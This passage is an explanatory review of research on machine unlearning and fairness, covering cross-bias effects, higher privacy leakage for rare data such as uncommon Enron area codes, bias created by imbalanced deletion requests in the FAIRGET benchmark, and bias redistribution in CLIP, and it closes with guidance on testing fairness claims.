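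Tests of decisions can nevertheless expose failures that sentence pairs can't. One BBQ question describes a meeting that started late because a man and a woman hadn't arrived. The woman was running the meeting and the man was responsible for taking the notes. When asked who the secretary was, the Mistral model still answered "the woman" after SDU. A model with a perfect stereotype score could make the same mistake.

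### Does unlearning one bias reduce others?

In 2024 there was some hope that unlearning bias against one group would also reduce bias against others. Lu's team had GPT-4 pick out the harmful words in hate speech against women, then used gradient ascent to make GPT-2 less likely to produce them. On CrowS-Pairs, the gender score fell from 58.40 to 56.11, the race score from 57.75 to 55.04, and the religion score from 67.62 to 63.81. The team suggested that words such as "women" and "Black" have similar representations in the model because both appear in text about discrimination.

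The results were weaker than they looked. Race and religion improved more than gender, although the update targeted only gender, so it may have made hostile sentences in general less likely. The change for religion was four sentence pairs out of 105.

Later experiments with larger models often found the opposite. Chand and colleagues reduced one bias at a time in ten models, using four methods including BiasEdit, and measured the effect on biases about gender, race, religion and profession. Reducing one bias frequently made another worse or made the model less coherent. Their religion results deserve little weight because that part of the test had only 78 examples, so a model with no preference would quite often score anywhere from 39 to 61 by chance.

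Paraschou and colleagues trained three models to give fair answers to BBQ's gender questions. Accuracy across all the questions improved for most types of bias. But on questions without enough evidence to answer, all three models became significantly less accurate on physical appearance, and accuracy also declined on sexual orientation and disability. They used preference training (DPO) rather than unlearning, but a developer would face the same risk with either. Correcting one bias can disturb others, just as unlearning one fact can damage related facts, and a pooled score may hide the harm.

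The 2024 finding is therefore best treated as a historical result. A developer who has reduced a model's gender bias cannot justify any claim about its racial bias without testing for it.

### Whose data is harder to forget?

The question of whether unlearning treats groups equally arises even when nobody is trying to remove a bias. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, asked whether unlearning protects rare data as well as it protects common data. Models tend to memorise rare examples more strongly, so they may be harder to remove. Most tests use a randomly chosen forget set, which would seldom include rare examples.

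Wei's team used emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. The Houston area code appears 135,307 times in the full collection, and the code for Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears once. The team built three kinds of forget set. The first contained random emails with phone numbers. The second contained the same emails with each area code changed to the rarest one, so any difference in results between these two sets must come from the area code. The third contained real emails with rare area codes.

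They measured leakage by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one. An attacker tries to tell forgotten emails from emails the model never saw, and AUC measures how well the attacker does:

$$\mathrm{PrivLeak}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

A value of zero is ideal, and a positive value means the model still responds to the emails as it would to text it was trained on. These are some of the results for GPT-2 with one type of attack. SCRUB trains the model so that its outputs differ from the original model's on forgotten data and match them on retained data. Langevin unlearning adds random noise during both the original training and the unlearning.

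| Method | Random emails | Same emails, rarest area code | Real emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 |
| SCRUB | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.160 | 0.258 | 0.264 |

Changing three digits raised leakage by about half or more in every row. The gap already existed before unlearning, so the main cause is probably how the model memorised the emails. SCRUB left leakage almost unchanged for all three sets. Gradient ascent and Langevin unlearning lowered it for all three, but the gap remained.

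Across two models, three datasets and several attacks, Wei and colleagues found at least 20% more leakage for rare data in most cases. One exception was gradient ascent on Llama-2 7B, which overshot and produced negative leakage values, meaning that the forgotten emails looked less familiar than they would to a retrained model. An attacker can detect this too, and the values for the random emails were further from zero than those for the rare ones.

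"Minority" in this paper means any value that is rare in the training data, whether or not it is demographic. The experiments show that people with unusual data may get weaker protection. Members of a small ethnic or linguistic community could well be among them, but the experiments didn't test that directly. Wei's team recommend reporting the worst result across the three kinds of forget set, which is good advice whatever the cause.

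### When one group makes most of the requests

Even if a model forgets everyone equally well, the forgetting may change how it treats the people who remain. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (Orsingher, De Min and colleagues, 2026) studies this with FAIRGET, a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, so the results may not carry over to text-only models. FAIRGET has 4,000 invented people, 40,000 generated photographs and about 225,000 questions and answers. Researchers train a model on a balanced set of people, then try to make it forget a set drawn mainly or entirely from one group, such as right-wing men.

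This imbalance is realistic, because people's concern for privacy varies with income, education and where they live. It can also create a bias that wasn't there before. Suppose the training data contains 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is right-wing. If 25 right-wing men ask for deletion, only 33% of the remaining men are right-wing (25 of 75), compared with 50% of the women. A model trained on the remaining data could learn that men are less likely to be right-wing. If it always guesses the more likely answer, it will exaggerate the difference.

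FAIRGET measures the difference with demographic parity. The model sees people it has never encountered, and its prediction of an attribute such as political orientation should not depend on a protected attribute such as gender:

$$P(\hat Y=y\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=y\mid A\neq a)$$

Here *Ŷ* is the model's prediction and *A* is the protected attribute. The parity gap is the difference between the two sides, in percentage points. These are results for a Qwen model after half of the right-wing men had asked for deletion:

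| Version | Correct about forgotten people (%) | Correct about retained people (%) | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.91 | 67.24 | 4.25 |
| Retrained without the forgotten people | 17.20 | 67.63 | 30.42 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.13 | 57.53 | 1.24 |
| SimNPO | 42.79 | 61.77 | 6.61 |
| FAUN | 34.83 | 57.59 | 0.18 |

The retrained model is the least fair by a wide margin. This is a problem for using retraining as the standard of success, because an algorithm that matched the retrained model perfectly would reproduce its bias. Some of the other methods may look fairer only because they removed less information. Gradient ascent, for example, failed to remove most of the information about the people to be forgotten.

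FAUN, the team's own method, tries to forget the individuals without changing what the model believes about their group. It averages the model's activations for each person to be forgotten, and does the same for the retained data. It then removes the directions that are most typical of the forget set as a whole, on the assumption that these mainly represent the group. This leaves *h̃_i* for person *i* and *h̃_r* for the retained data. During training, FAUN shifts the activations for a retained example towards the forgotten person,

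$$h_r\leftarrow h_r+\alpha\,(\tilde h_i-\tilde h_r)$$

and trains the model to give the retained example's answer anyway. The model learns to respond to anything resembling the forgotten person with facts about somebody else. Without the step that removes the group directions, the parity gap was 23.32.

FAUN's advantage is less consistent than that figure suggests. On another model, Idefics3-8B, FAUN's gap for right-wing men was 1.02 and SimNPO's was 25.19. When adults with low net worth made the requests, FAUN's gap was 6.35 and SimNPO's was 4.90. The paper's introduction compares 6.35 with 25.19, but those figures come from different forget sets. FAUN also reduced the Qwen model's score on a general test of visual perception from 1,462 to 1,249.

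Orsingher and colleagues combine their measurements into a single score that compares forgetting with the retrained model and fairness with a parity gap of zero. The ideal model under this score forgets as a retrained model would but is fairer. Many people would want such a model, but aiming for it means giving up the promise that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data.

### Forgetting a group in vision models

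Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (*Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, 2026) asked what happens when a model forgets a whole demographic group. They used CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions, to sort photographs of celebrities into young women, young men, old women and old men. Again, these are not text-only models, and none of the three methods they tried retrains the model.

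The simplest method deletes the caption for young women, so the model can no longer choose it. In the smallest model described, accuracy on young women fell from 98.76% to zero, while accuracy on old women rose by 71 percentage points and accuracy on young men by less than one. In the model's representations of captions and faces, young women are closer to old women (similarity 0.945) than to young men (0.885), so without the correct caption the model tends to get their gender right and their age wrong.

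Haruna and colleagues describe this as bias moving from one group to another, and report that the parity gap widened from 0.73 to 0.97. But their gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across all four groups, including the forgotten one. Once accuracy on young women is zero, the gap must equal the highest accuracy among the other groups, however fairly the model treats those groups. The jump in accuracy on old women also occurs partly because the model can no longer mislabel them as young. The effect on young women is more worrying, because the model may now describe them as old.

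The geometry is still a useful warning for language models. If a developer makes a model less likely to associate one nationality with crime, that probability must shift to other outputs, which could include ones that associate a similar nationality with crime. Researchers could test for this by measuring the associations for every nationality before and after the update, since measuring only the targeted nationality would miss the shift.

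### The claim each target can support

When the target is a text, a developer can make two claims about fairness, though neither implies that a bias has been removed. The first is that the model treats groups as it would have if it had never seen the text. Testing this requires comparison with a model retrained without the text, which may itself be unfair. The second is that deletion works equally well for different people, provided the tests compare the model's leakage with the retrained model's, separately for each group and for rare data, and report the worst result.

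If the target is a concept, one can claim that the model no longer associates a particular group with a particular trait. To test this, the tester has to ask reworded and indirect questions about the association, and ask the same questions about other groups in case the association has moved to them. The tester also has to check that the model can still give legitimate facts about the group and recognise the stereotype when someone else uses it. For deletion requests about people, the equivalent claim is that unlearning has removed everyone's facts to the same extent, and the tester has to ask equally hard questions about members of each group.

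A behaviour target supports the claim closest to what people usually mean by fairness, which is that changing only a person's group doesn't change a given kind of decision. Because the tests define the behaviour, the claim covers only decisions like the ones tested. A suitable test would use *N* pairs of cases that are identical except for the group, *a* or *b*, and measure

$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\,p(\text{yes}\mid x_i,a)-p(\text{yes}\mid x_i,b)\,\big|$$

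If a model favours women by 0.3 for a nursing job and men by 0.3 for a surgical one, the ordinary average difference is zero but *D* is 0.3. The test should include cases with clear evidence, so that a model can't pass by refusing to decide. It should also include groups that the developer never meant to affect. A developer who wants to promise equal protection from harmful outputs can similarly compare how often the same attacks extract private information about members of each group.
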